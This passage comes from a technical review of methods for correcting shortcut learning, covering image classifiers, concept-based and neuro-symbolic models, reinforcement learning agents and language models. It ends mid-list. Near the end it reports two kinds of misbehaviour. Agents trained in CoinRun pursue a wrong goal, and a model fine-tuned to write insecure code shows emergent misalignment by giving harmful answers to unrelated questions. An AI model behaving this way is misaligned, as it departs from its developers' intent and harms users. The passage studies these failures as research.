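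A standard ResNet-50 did better. Accuracy on its true worst group rose from 39.6% to 56.1% when the penalty was applied to explanations from its last convolutional layer, but reached only 42.4% when it was applied to pixel-level explanations. Pixel-level explanations of standard networks are noisy, which may make them hard to steer.

### Pairs that differ only in the shortcut

*Invariance Pair Guidance* shows the network what to ignore through pairs of pictures. Each pair contains the same bird on two backgrounds, one land and one water. Every training step has two parts:

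1. **Correction.** The network adjusts its weights so that both pictures in a pair produce the same internal evidence for each class. A second term keeps the evidence for waterbirds and landbirds at least a fixed distance apart, because a network that treated every picture alike would satisfy the first term perfectly.
2. **Ordinary training.** The network then learns from a batch of labelled training pictures. If its predictions differ within too many pairs, this update shrinks to a fraction of the correction. In the best setting for Waterbirds-100%, the limit was 10% of pairs and the fraction was one tenth.

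Worst-group accuracy reached 86.3% with 124 pairs, compared with 37.9% for ordinary training. It was 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208, so most of the benefit came from the first 40. Training took about three times as much computation as ordinary training, though a smaller batch of pairs would cut this to about one and a half times.

Unlike boxes or phrases, these pairs include counterexamples, because one picture in each pair shows a bird on the wrong background. The method is also given each pair's class, so it has 124 labelled counterexamples. Group DRO's result of about 85% with the 240 counterexamples in the original Waterbirds is therefore a fairer comparison than GALS. Because both pictures in a pair show the same bird, the pairs also isolate the background as the feature to ignore, which ordinary counterexamples don't do.

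### Naming the background instead

A method could score better on Waterbirds-100% just by favouring compact objects over scenery. To check for this, all three groups also ran the reversed task, in which the background is the intended feature. For GALS, the phrases became "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape". Rao and colleagues used the area outside the box, and the third group reversed its pairs so that the bird was the feature to ignore.

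The table gives worst-group accuracy on both tasks. For the boxes, it uses whichever group actually did worst.

| Method | Extra supervision | Naming the bird | Naming the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, GALS set-up | none | 34.3% | 72.9% |
| GALS | a few phrases, plus CLIP | 56.7% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary training, standard network, box set-up | none | 39.6% | 46.3% |
| Boxes, standard network | boxes on about 48 pictures | 56.1% | 56.5% |
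| Ordinary training, B-cos network, box set-up | none | 37.2% | 56.6% |
| Boxes, B-cos network | boxes on about 48 pictures | 40.4% | 62.8% |
| Ordinary training, pair set-up | none | 37.9% | 62.7% |
| Invariance pairs | 124 pairs | 86.3% | 86.7% |

The safest comparison is between a method and ordinary training in the same set-up. Petryk and colleagues tuned their networks on a validation set that contains counterexamples, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* follows their protocol. Rao and colleagues removed the counterexamples from their validation set so that tuning could not use them, which makes their test stricter. *Invariance Pair Guidance* lists GALS at 72.9% on the reversed task, but that is the score of Petryk and colleagues' ordinary network. Training with the pairs therefore beats GALS by about 6.5 points on that task, not the reported 13.8.

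Every method in the table improved on both tasks, so none of them merely favours objects. The box experiments give the cleanest evidence. Without boxes, the standard network correctly classified 53.7% of waterbirds on land when the task was to name the bird, and 46.3% when it was to name the background. These figures must add up to 100% because the same network answers both questions. With boxes, they were 60.7% and 56.5%, which add up to 117%. The scores vary by several points between runs, but landbirds on water show a similar rise, to 116%. Since the validation set had no counterexamples, the extra accuracy most likely came from the boxes.

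However, guidance did not always help. When Rao and colleagues applied the Energy loss to the standard network's pixel-level explanations, overall accuracy at naming backgrounds fell from 78.1% to 75.1%.

### Generated counterexamples with a teacher

Counterfactual knowledge distillation has an image generator produce the missing counterexamples and a teacher check them. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, with a web page on which a person judges each picture by pressing a button. In the bird example, it would work as follows:

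1. Take a picture that the network calls a waterbird, and have the generator change it as little as possible until the network calls it a landbird.
2. Ask the teacher whether the bird itself has changed. If the generator has only replaced the lake with trees, the answer is no.
3. Add that picture to the training data with its original label, "waterbird".
4. Retrain the network and repeat.

The network's weakness determines what the generator changes, so the teacher does not need to suspect the background in advance. A perfect shortcut makes validation accuracy useless, so the method replaces it with feedback accuracy, the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

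Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested a newer version on five datasets, four of which had 1,000 examples each. In one, the task was to tell light squares from dark ones, and background brightness was a strong but imperfect shortcut. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 51.1% to 94.5%. For portraits of smiling and serious people, with a copyright tag as the shortcut, it rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. When the shortcut was perfect, the method remained effective on both datasets, whereas last-layer retraining could not run.

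But the teacher in most of these experiments was another network trained on data without the correlation, so it had seen the counterexamples missing from the student's data. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a much weaker shortcut and a single round of feedback. The person's judgements improved the network, while random judgements reduced its accuracy to chance. These results don't show how well a person could correct a perfect shortcut in realistic pictures, and Bender and colleagues concede that judging thousands of images by hand is impractical.

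The choice of generator also matters, since accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1% with two of three older generators. A generator that always changes the bird and the background together would never produce a useful counterexample.

### Language without a map

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language can help without pointing to any part of the picture. The explicit method uses a language model to convert a written description of each class to a list of numbers, then trains the image network so that similarities between pictures match similarities between the descriptions of their classes. The implicit method places a frozen piece of a language model between the image network and its final layer.

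The table shows accuracy on combinations that were rare or absent in training. In the portraits, the task is to name the person's gender, and hair colour is the shortcut.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Women without blonde hair | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Men with blonde hair | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |

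Gowda and colleagues call the portrait combinations "unseen" in one place and "rare or unseen" in another, so the portraits may not test a perfect shortcut. A third dataset is a clearer test. Each of its ten classes of small pictures has its own colour tint, which is removed or altered in the test pictures. Accuracy rose only from 16.5% to 18.2% with the explicit method and to 18.5% with the implicit one, compared with 10% for guessing.

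The explicit method probably helps little when the shortcut is perfect. Every waterbird has the same description, so the target similarity between two pictures depends only on their labels. A network that represents only the background can match those targets as well as one that represents only the bird, so any benefit must come from a change in the network's inductive bias.

The study's control experiments fit this explanation. On the portraits, the explicit method raised overall accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%. It still reached 68.9% with descriptions assigned to the wrong classes, and 67.3% with a language model whose weights were random. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on the meaning of the language. The implicit method reached 75.9%, compared with 70.9% after the researchers shuffled the language model's weights.

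### Satisfying the penalty and keeping the shortcut

A network can sometimes satisfy a penalty on its explanations while still using the shortcut. Suppose the background *s* is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the network's score is 5 × tanh(10*s*), a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Changing the background from water to land moves the score from 5 to −5. But at +1 and −1, the only values in training, the slope is about 0.0000004, so the gradient penalty is almost zero. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can vanish far from the decision boundary.

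Maps from deep layers can also highlight the duck when the prediction depends on the lake. Each cell in such a layer draws on a large part of the picture, so the cells that cover the duck can contain information about the lake.

One response is to change the masked pixels by larger amounts during training and train the model to keep its prediction the same. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) tested this on a harder Decoy MNIST, in which the digit and the decoy swap places at random. Gradient penalties and two perturbation methods each improved on ordinary training by similar amounts. Combining a perturbation method with a gradient penalty worked far better than using either alone.

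In practice, the penalties often fail in a simpler way, by only partly moving the network's attention. On Waterbirds-100%, Petryk and colleagues found that the brightest point of an explanation map fell on the bird in 46% of pictures after ordinary training and 59% after GALS. A developer should therefore test a guided network on edited pictures and not rely on its maps, which the training has optimised directly.

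### Features that share the same pixels

A mask can separate a duck from a lake, but not features that occupy the same part of the image, such as a tomato's colour and shape. Petryk and colleagues state this limit for GALS and give the example of judging a person's age when race is the shortcut. Age and race are visible in the same face, so a mask cannot keep one and exclude the other.

Bender and colleagues worked with a real case of this kind, in which an industrial partner needed to distinguish two stages of follicles, the structures in an ovary that contain egg cells, in microscope images from rats. The correct criterion is the arrangement of the cells around the egg, but follicles at the later stage are usually also larger. A box around the follicle would include both features. With generated counterexamples, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The generator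 at first changed the network's answer by altering the size of the follicles, but after training it altered the cells.

Pairs can also separate such features if someone can change one without the other. In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, recolouring digits was easy, and the network scored 72.8%, nearly the same as a network given grey digits. Portraits were harder to edit. An image generator changed each person's gender and kept the hair colour, but it changed other things too. With 1,208 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, well below Group DRO's 88.9%. The original shortcuts in both datasets had exceptions, so these results show how well edits can isolate a feature, but not how well they overcome a perfect shortcut.

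### What the annotator has to know

To draw a box or write a phrase, a designer must know the intended feature but doesn't need to suspect the background, whereas masking a grey square or making a pair requires knowing the shortcut. Boxes and phrases therefore protect better against unexpected shortcuts outside the marked area, but they don't protect against shortcuts inside it, such as the outline of a pasted bird or the contrast of a particular scanner.

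A teacher who judges generated pictures only needs to recognise whether the intended feature has changed. This is easy when the pictures show ducks, and manageable when they show follicles and the teacher is a biologist who knows how follicles develop. If specialists do not know which visible signs indicate a disease, they cannot reliably mark the relevant pixels or judge the edits. Specifying the feature in other ways, such as through concepts or rules, requires the same knowledge.

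### Guides with shortcuts of their own

CLIP learned from web captions, and Petryk and colleagues warn that it may have absorbed stereotypes and other biases. Its maps also sometimes miss the bird, and the classifier then tends to focus on the wrong region too. The risk is smaller here because CLIP only has to locate the bird, and a person can check a few dozen maps before training. Bias is harder to notice when it affects which parts of a face CLIP highlights.

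A teacher network can pass on its mistakes more directly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how the student's decision boundary grows more like the teacher's with each round. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* argues that the method should tolerate a teacher's errors about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels, which is plausible if the errors are occasional. But a teacher that classifies by background would call a duck in a forest a landbird every time, and would approve edits that it should reject.

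## Specifying the task through concepts and rules

Masks cannot separate features that share the same pixels, but designers can also specify a task by naming the properties that matter and the rule that links them to the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* attributes shortcuts partly to defining tasks only through images and labels, but notes that defining a task more precisely, and collecting the data this requires, is itself hard.

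### Concept bottlenecks

A concept, in this literature, is a property that people can name, such as webbed feet or a red traffic light. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a list of concepts from the image and then predicts the label from that list alone. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give the example of grading knee X-rays, where the concepts include the joint space and bony growths. If the network misjudges the joint space, a doctor can correct that entry and the model recomputes the grade. Training minimises

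label loss + *λ* × concept loss

so somebody has to label the concepts in the training images as well as the classes.

In Waterbirds-100%, these extra labels would help only if the concepts varied within a class. If every waterbird and no landbird had webbed feet, the labels for webbed feet would duplicate the class labels, and the network could predict them from the background. A hooked beak, which some birds in each class have, would be much harder to predict from the background.

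Networks can also encode extra information in the concept scores, which is called concept leakage. A score of 0.93 for webbed feet instead of 0.90 might indicate to the second stage that the picture contains a lake. Sinha and Zhang also describe a study in which models kept scoring concepts after the researchers had covered the relevant part of the image.

### Corrections in CLEVR-Hans

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) tested whether users could correct a model by talking about concepts instead of pixels. They built CLEVR-Hans, the set of computer-generated scenes mentioned at the start. In the three-class version, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but in training the large cube is always grey. The second class has a small metal cube and a small sphere, which is always metal in training. The third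 class has no shortcut. In the test set, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be rubber.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls the dataset "semi-perfect", a term that fits the first class poorly because every training scene in that class contains the grey cube. A grey cube alone may not identify the class, since parts of one class's rule can appear in scenes from other classes. But "large grey cube and large cylinder" fits the training labels exactly as well as the intended rule.

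The model has one module that lists each object's size, shape, colour and material, and another that predicts the class from the list. Feedback marks which entries should matter, and a penalty pushes the second module's explanations towards those entries. The table gives accuracy on validation scenes, which contain the shortcuts, and on test scenes, which don't.

| Model | 3 classes, validation | 3 classes, test | 7 classes, validation | 7 classes, test |
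|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Image network, corrected with masks | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Concept model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Concept model, corrected with class rules | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Masks barely helped with three classes, as one would expect when the grey covers the same pixels as the cube. The concept model did better, but Stammer and colleagues had trained its first module on scenes with concept labels, and their simulated user supplied the true class rules. When they gave the second module the correct object lists, its test accuracy was nearly perfect, so most of the remaining errors came from misread objects.

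They also tried a single rule for all scenes, never to use the colour grey. Test accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The rule fixed the shortcut based on grey but apparently harmed the other two classes, whose average accuracy must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

A neuro-symbolic predictor combines a neural network that recognises concepts with a fixed, hand-written logical rule that turns them into a label. Suppose a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats them as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Labelling concepts is expensive, so many researchers leave them unlabelled and train the network until the rule produces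 the right labels.

The network can achieve this with the wrong concepts. If it classifies every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, the car still stops whenever it should. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses such solutions, known as reasoning shortcuts. They become harmful when somebody reuses the concepts. An ambulance that used them and was allowed to pass red lights in an emergency would not stop for a pedestrian.

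More varied pictures don't help here, because the two readings of this rule give the same answer on every possible street scene. By contrast, one labelled picture of a duck on grass is enough to show that the label refers to the bird rather than the background.

A smaller example uses two handwritten binary digits. One shared recogniser reads both, and the label is either their XOR (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) or their sum. The recogniser can read each kind of digit as 0 or 1, which gives four possible mappings.

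| Reading | XOR, all pairs seen | Sum, all pairs seen | Sum, only (0, 1) seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | fits | fits | fits |
| 0 and 1 swapped | fits | fails on (0, 0) | fits |
| Everything is 0 | fails on (0, 1) | fails on (0, 1) | fails |
| Everything is 1 | fails on (0, 1) | fails on (0, 0) | fails |
| Readings that fit | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No amount of data rules out the swap with XOR, whereas with the sum, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) rule it out, but only if they occur in training.

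### Counting the readings that fit

Marconato and colleagues turn this table into a general formula. The number of readings that fit is

sum over *α* in *A* of 1[ *β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data ]

Here *g* is a true combination of concepts, *α* is a reading that turns it into another combination, and *β* is the rule. The bracket counts 1 if the reading gives the right label throughout and 0 otherwise. *A* contains the readings that the architecture allows. The correct reading always fits, so a count of 1 means that there are no reasoning shortcuts. (A later overview, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, subtracts the correct reading, so there the safe number is 0.)

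The number of readings that fit the labels depends heavily on the architecture. A network that reads both digits at once can map each of the four pairs to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. Of these, 16 fit XOR, because each of the two pairs labelled 0 can map to either of those two, and the same is true of the two pairs labelled 1. In general, each label that *M* combinations produce multiplies the count by *M^M*. For the sum, the count is 1 × 1 × 2² = 4, and the three wrong readings only mix up the order of the digits.

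Listing every reading soon becomes impractical. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks that includes a program for counting the readings before training. For three binary digits with every combination in the data, the program finds 6 readings for AND and 24 for XOR. These counts seem to include the correct reading, since three digits can be reordered in 6 ways without changing either label, and flipping any two digits also leaves the XOR label unchanged, which multiplies the 6 by 4. With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192.

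*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a counterexample to show that checking for simple swaps is not enough. Suppose the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the label is the first digit minus the second, modulo 3. Swapping any two digits makes some labels wrong, but reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 leaves every label correct. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes how such symmetries can group shortcuts into families, so that testers can treat each family as one failure.

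### How often models learn them

In experiments, networks usually learn a wrong reading when one fits the labels, although this isn't guaranteed. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on every combination of digits and kept 30 runs of each system that fitted the labels almost perfectly. DeepProbLog computes probabilities as in the traffic example, Semantic Loss penalises a network for breaking the rule, and Logic Tensor Networks treat statements as true to a degree. All the runs learned a reasoning shortcut on the XOR of three digits, and between 83% and 100% did on sums of digits from 0 to 9.

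When the architecture kept the digits separate, the share fell to zero on both tasks. This is consistent with the two-digit table, because swapping 0 and 1 changes all three digits, which reverses their XOR.

Separate reading fails when the data leave out too many pairs. A task called MNIST-EvenOdd asks for the sum of two digits but trains on only 16 of the 100 pairs, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. Semantic Loss scored 99.3% on the labels and 0.2% on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms.)

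In the rsbench experiments, models predicted labels less accurately when they reused such concepts under new rules. On computer-generated street scenes, DeepProbLog scored 80% on the labels and 49% on the concepts, and its label score fell to 62% under the ambulance rules. The label score of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82% to 72%. An ordinary network's label score fell from 93% to 47%, but it had no explicit rule to replace, so its drop is weaker evidence about its concepts.

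### Remedies

Each remedy removes readings from the count, and the formula shows which ones.

Training a model on several tasks that share the same concepts can rule out shortcuts, because the concepts have to satisfy every task's rule. A sum of 3 could come from 0 and 3 or from 1 and 2, but if the product is 2, the digits must be 1 and 2. In a small test by Marconato and colleagues, models trained on sums alone scored 0% on the digits, models trained on products alone scored 38% to 78%, and models trained on both scored at least 98%. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts with a different rule.

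Reconstruction also requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts. This rules out mapping two digits to the same concept, because that concept wouldn't determine which digit to draw. It doesn't rule out swapping two digits, since the model can learn to draw a 0 whenever its concept is "1".

A concept label rules out every reading that contradicts it. In the XOR example, one labelled picture of a 0 prevents the network from swapping 0 and 1, provided it treats other zeros the same way. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) likewise argues that one labelled image per digit is enough to choose between readings that fit the task equally well.

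That proviso is important. In *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) make the network classify each image by its distance from the labelled examples, so one label influences every similar image. The table gives scores for the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd. The last row comes from Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments and the others from Marconato and colleagues. The entropy penalty pushes a model to use all the digits about equally often.

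| Extra information | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Labels for two of the ten digits | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Those labels and the entropy penalty | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| One labelled image per digit, compared by distance | 96% | 98% | 95% |

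When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead used the labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, to pretrain an ordinary recogniser, DeepProbLog scored only 55%. How a model uses the labels can therefore matter as much as how many there are.

### Models that report their ambiguity

If the data are consistent with two readings, a model could at least report both. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the target as giving equal probability to every reading consistent with the data. For a picture of 0 and 1 in the XOR task, the model should give probability one half each to (0, 1) and (1, 0).

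Many systems cannot express this ambiguity because they predict each concept independently. If each digit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the four pairs are equally likely and the XOR is right only half the time. Training therefore pushes the model toward one reading, with no evidence for it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists ensembles and diffusion models as ways to avoid this. Their uncertainty can show people which concepts to label, although the models don't remove the ambiguity themselves.

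### When the model learns the rule too

Most concept bottlenecks learn the rule from data, which leaves more room for error. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd, when the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. A model can reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right label for every training pair, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. In their experiments, remedies that work with a fixed rule often failed when the model also had to learn the rule.

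### How much specification is enough

In principle, a specification is enough when the rule, the data, the architecture and any concept labels together allow only the correct interpretation of the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that in that case, under some conditions, a model that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts. For example, the image must reveal every concept, and each combination of concepts must have one label.

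Real models fit the labels imperfectly, and their concept error can be much larger than their label error. When a single recogniser reads two digits and the label is their sum, the proven bound on the concept error shrinks only with the square root of the label error. Up to a constant factor, the bound allows a concept error of 10% when the label error is 1%.

The number of labels needed ranges from none, for sums with every pair in the data, to one per concept in MNIST-EvenOdd. Real scenes need far more. BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images, has 21 concepts and 16,082 training images, so labelling everything takes about 338,000 judgements. With concept labels, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 39% to 61% in the tests by Marconato and colleagues, while its label score fell from 71% to 68%. Some of the labels were poor, especially for the concepts behind left turns. Andolfi and Giunchiglia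 labelled only 126 images, or about 2,600 judgements, and their concept score rose from 8% to 16%, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. (The two papers' scores are not directly comparable.)

A model learns concepts much less well when even a few of them have no example. On a task with three shapes and three colours, Andolfi and Giunchiglia's version of DeepProbLog scored 94% on the concepts when it had an example of each, 65% when one concept had no example, and 42% when two had none.

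Sinha and Zhang note that language models can now supply some concept labels, which saves work. If nobody can name the concepts, a model can learn its own, and people can interpret them afterwards. On data with a perfect shortcut, one of those learned concepts may well be the shortcut.

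## Reinforcement learning agents and language models

Perfect shortcuts also arise when models are trained on rewards or preferred answers instead of labels. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the rewards do not distinguish the goal the designers intended from the other one. The same ambiguity arises when all of a language model's example answers share two properties and its developers want only one of them.

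### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed the game so that the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied, so the agent could not memorise a route, but it would earn the same reward on every level whether it learned to get the coin or to go to the right-hand end.

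When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" calls this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. If the agent had merely got stuck, that would count as a failure of capability.

The score alone can hide the problem, since an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% that a baseline agent achieved. The paper suggests that the difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

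Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, and its actor, which chooses the moves, had learned different shortcuts. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall and kept going right, all 114 times. At least three goals therefore fit the training levels: reach the coin, reach the wall and move right.

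In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The image networks that Scimeca and colleagues tested also relied on colour over shape.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more often, and higher percentages helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then handled coins anywhere in the level. In a maze with cheese in its upper right corner, however, the agent kept using location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

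These counterexamples take very little work to make once someone thinks of moving the coin. They only have to change the level generator, because the game awards the points wherever the coin is. To get a counterexample like a waterbird on land, someone has to find a picture and label it.

### Choosing training levels by regret

A designer may not think of the coin's position, but a generator that varies many things at once might occasionally move it. Training could then repeat those rare levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for them by regret, the difference between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the agent gets:

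*G(π; θ)* = max over *π′* of *V(π′; θ)* − *V(π; θ)*

Here *θ* is the level, *π* is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), and *V* is the expected reward.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner on 99% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99 points. Ordinary training maximises the average but never reaches the exact maximum, so it may well settle on this behaviour. But on a level with the cheese elsewhere, the same mouse can score 1 point less than the best possible, a regret of 1. A procedure that selects levels with high regret would train the mouse on such levels until it learned to look for the cheese.

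Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one make up at most a share *ε* of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can come within *ε* of the best average reward. By contrast, they prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the minimum loses at most *ε* on any mix of levels that the environment allows.

In experiments with simple maze games, random sampling of levels failed until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of them. All the regret-based methods succeeded when that share was 1%. The strongest method combined ACCEL, which also edits levels to make similar ones, with an exact calculation of regret. It worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

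Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve each level. Without one, the researchers estimated the best achievable reward from the agent's highest score so far. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. The agent rarely achieved a high score by chance on the levels that mattered, so the estimated regret for those levels was low.

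When no training level separates the goals, there is none to repeat, and ACCEL could succeed only if its edits created one, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on such a level. This assumption is safe for cheese in a maze, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

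### Removing features by hand: SHIFT

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether a person could remove a perfect shortcut from a text classifier without any counterexamples. They trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

Their method, SHIFT, relies on sparse autoencoders. These are networks that approximate a language model's internal activity *x* as a sum of features:

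*x* ≈ *f₁v₁* + *f₂v₂* + … + *b*

Each *v* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of that feature for a given piece of text, and *b* is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero for any one text, which tends to make the features easier to interpret than single neurons. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with a large effect. There were 67.
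2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature most, and the words it makes more likely. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies.

The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

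| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

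Concept bottleneck probing classifies each text by how close the model's representation of it is to a list of concepts. The methods in the last three rows use labelled counterexamples, which SHIFT does not use. Because the four groups are the same size, the combined accuracy on male nurses and female professors can be calculated from the profession and gender columns. SHIFT raised this accuracy from about 25% to 85%, and to 91% after retraining.

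SHIFT uses extra information besides the person's opinion. The texts in step 2 came from the Pile, a large general collection in which many women are not nurses, so a feature for "she" and a feature for nursing are active on different texts. In the training biographies, both features would be active on the same people, and a person would have more trouble telling them apart.

### When a person can recognise the feature

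A person can remove gender and keep profession only if the model's features separate them. Marks and colleagues planned to repeat SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. An earlier study, *FIND* (2020), asked people to disable features of text classifiers, but some features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which mix gender with occupation. On two datasets of abusive comments, disabling the features that crowd workers rejected increased gender bias. Disabling every feature that involved gender words mostly reduced the bias, but it removed 18 of 30 features on average, including some that also detected abuse.

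A feature may also have a different meaning in different data. Lee and colleagues, in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers identified in chat data but that did not generalise to ordinary web text. They warn that the same could happen to a feature found in data where gender and profession go together. Sparse autoencoders also miss part of the model's activity (between 1% and 15% of its variance in experiments by Marks and colleagues), and a person cannot inspect a shortcut hidden in that part.

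Later papers have reused the biography test, but not always with people choosing the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from more specialised autoencoders, but the features were chosen using the balanced data, so the result doesn't add evidence that people can choose them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returns to selecting gender features by hand, from candidates found with a sparse linear classifier, and compares this approach with SHIFT on three language models.

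The features in the biographies case are also easy to judge, because people already know that gender is not what makes someone a nurse. Even a specialist might be unsure how to judge 67 features from a model that reads medical records.

### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept while the model is learning. Someone first has to identify a direction *v* in the model's internal activity that represents the concept. During fine-tuning, the method deletes that direction from the activity *h*:

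*h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

where *v* has length 1. The two-weight model of birds and backgrounds shows why this can work. Deleting the background makes *s* zero in every training example, so the score is just *w_b b*. All the gradient then goes to the bird's weight, and the background's weight stays at its starting value.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that deleting a concept requires knowing which one to look for, and that it also removes any legitimate use the pretrained model made of that concept. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each training example fits both "write insecure code" and "act like a malicious person". Few people would have thought to look for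 the second before researchers discovered the effect.

Their own method, GRASP, needs no labels for the concept:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change, a pair of unit vectors *u* and *v*.
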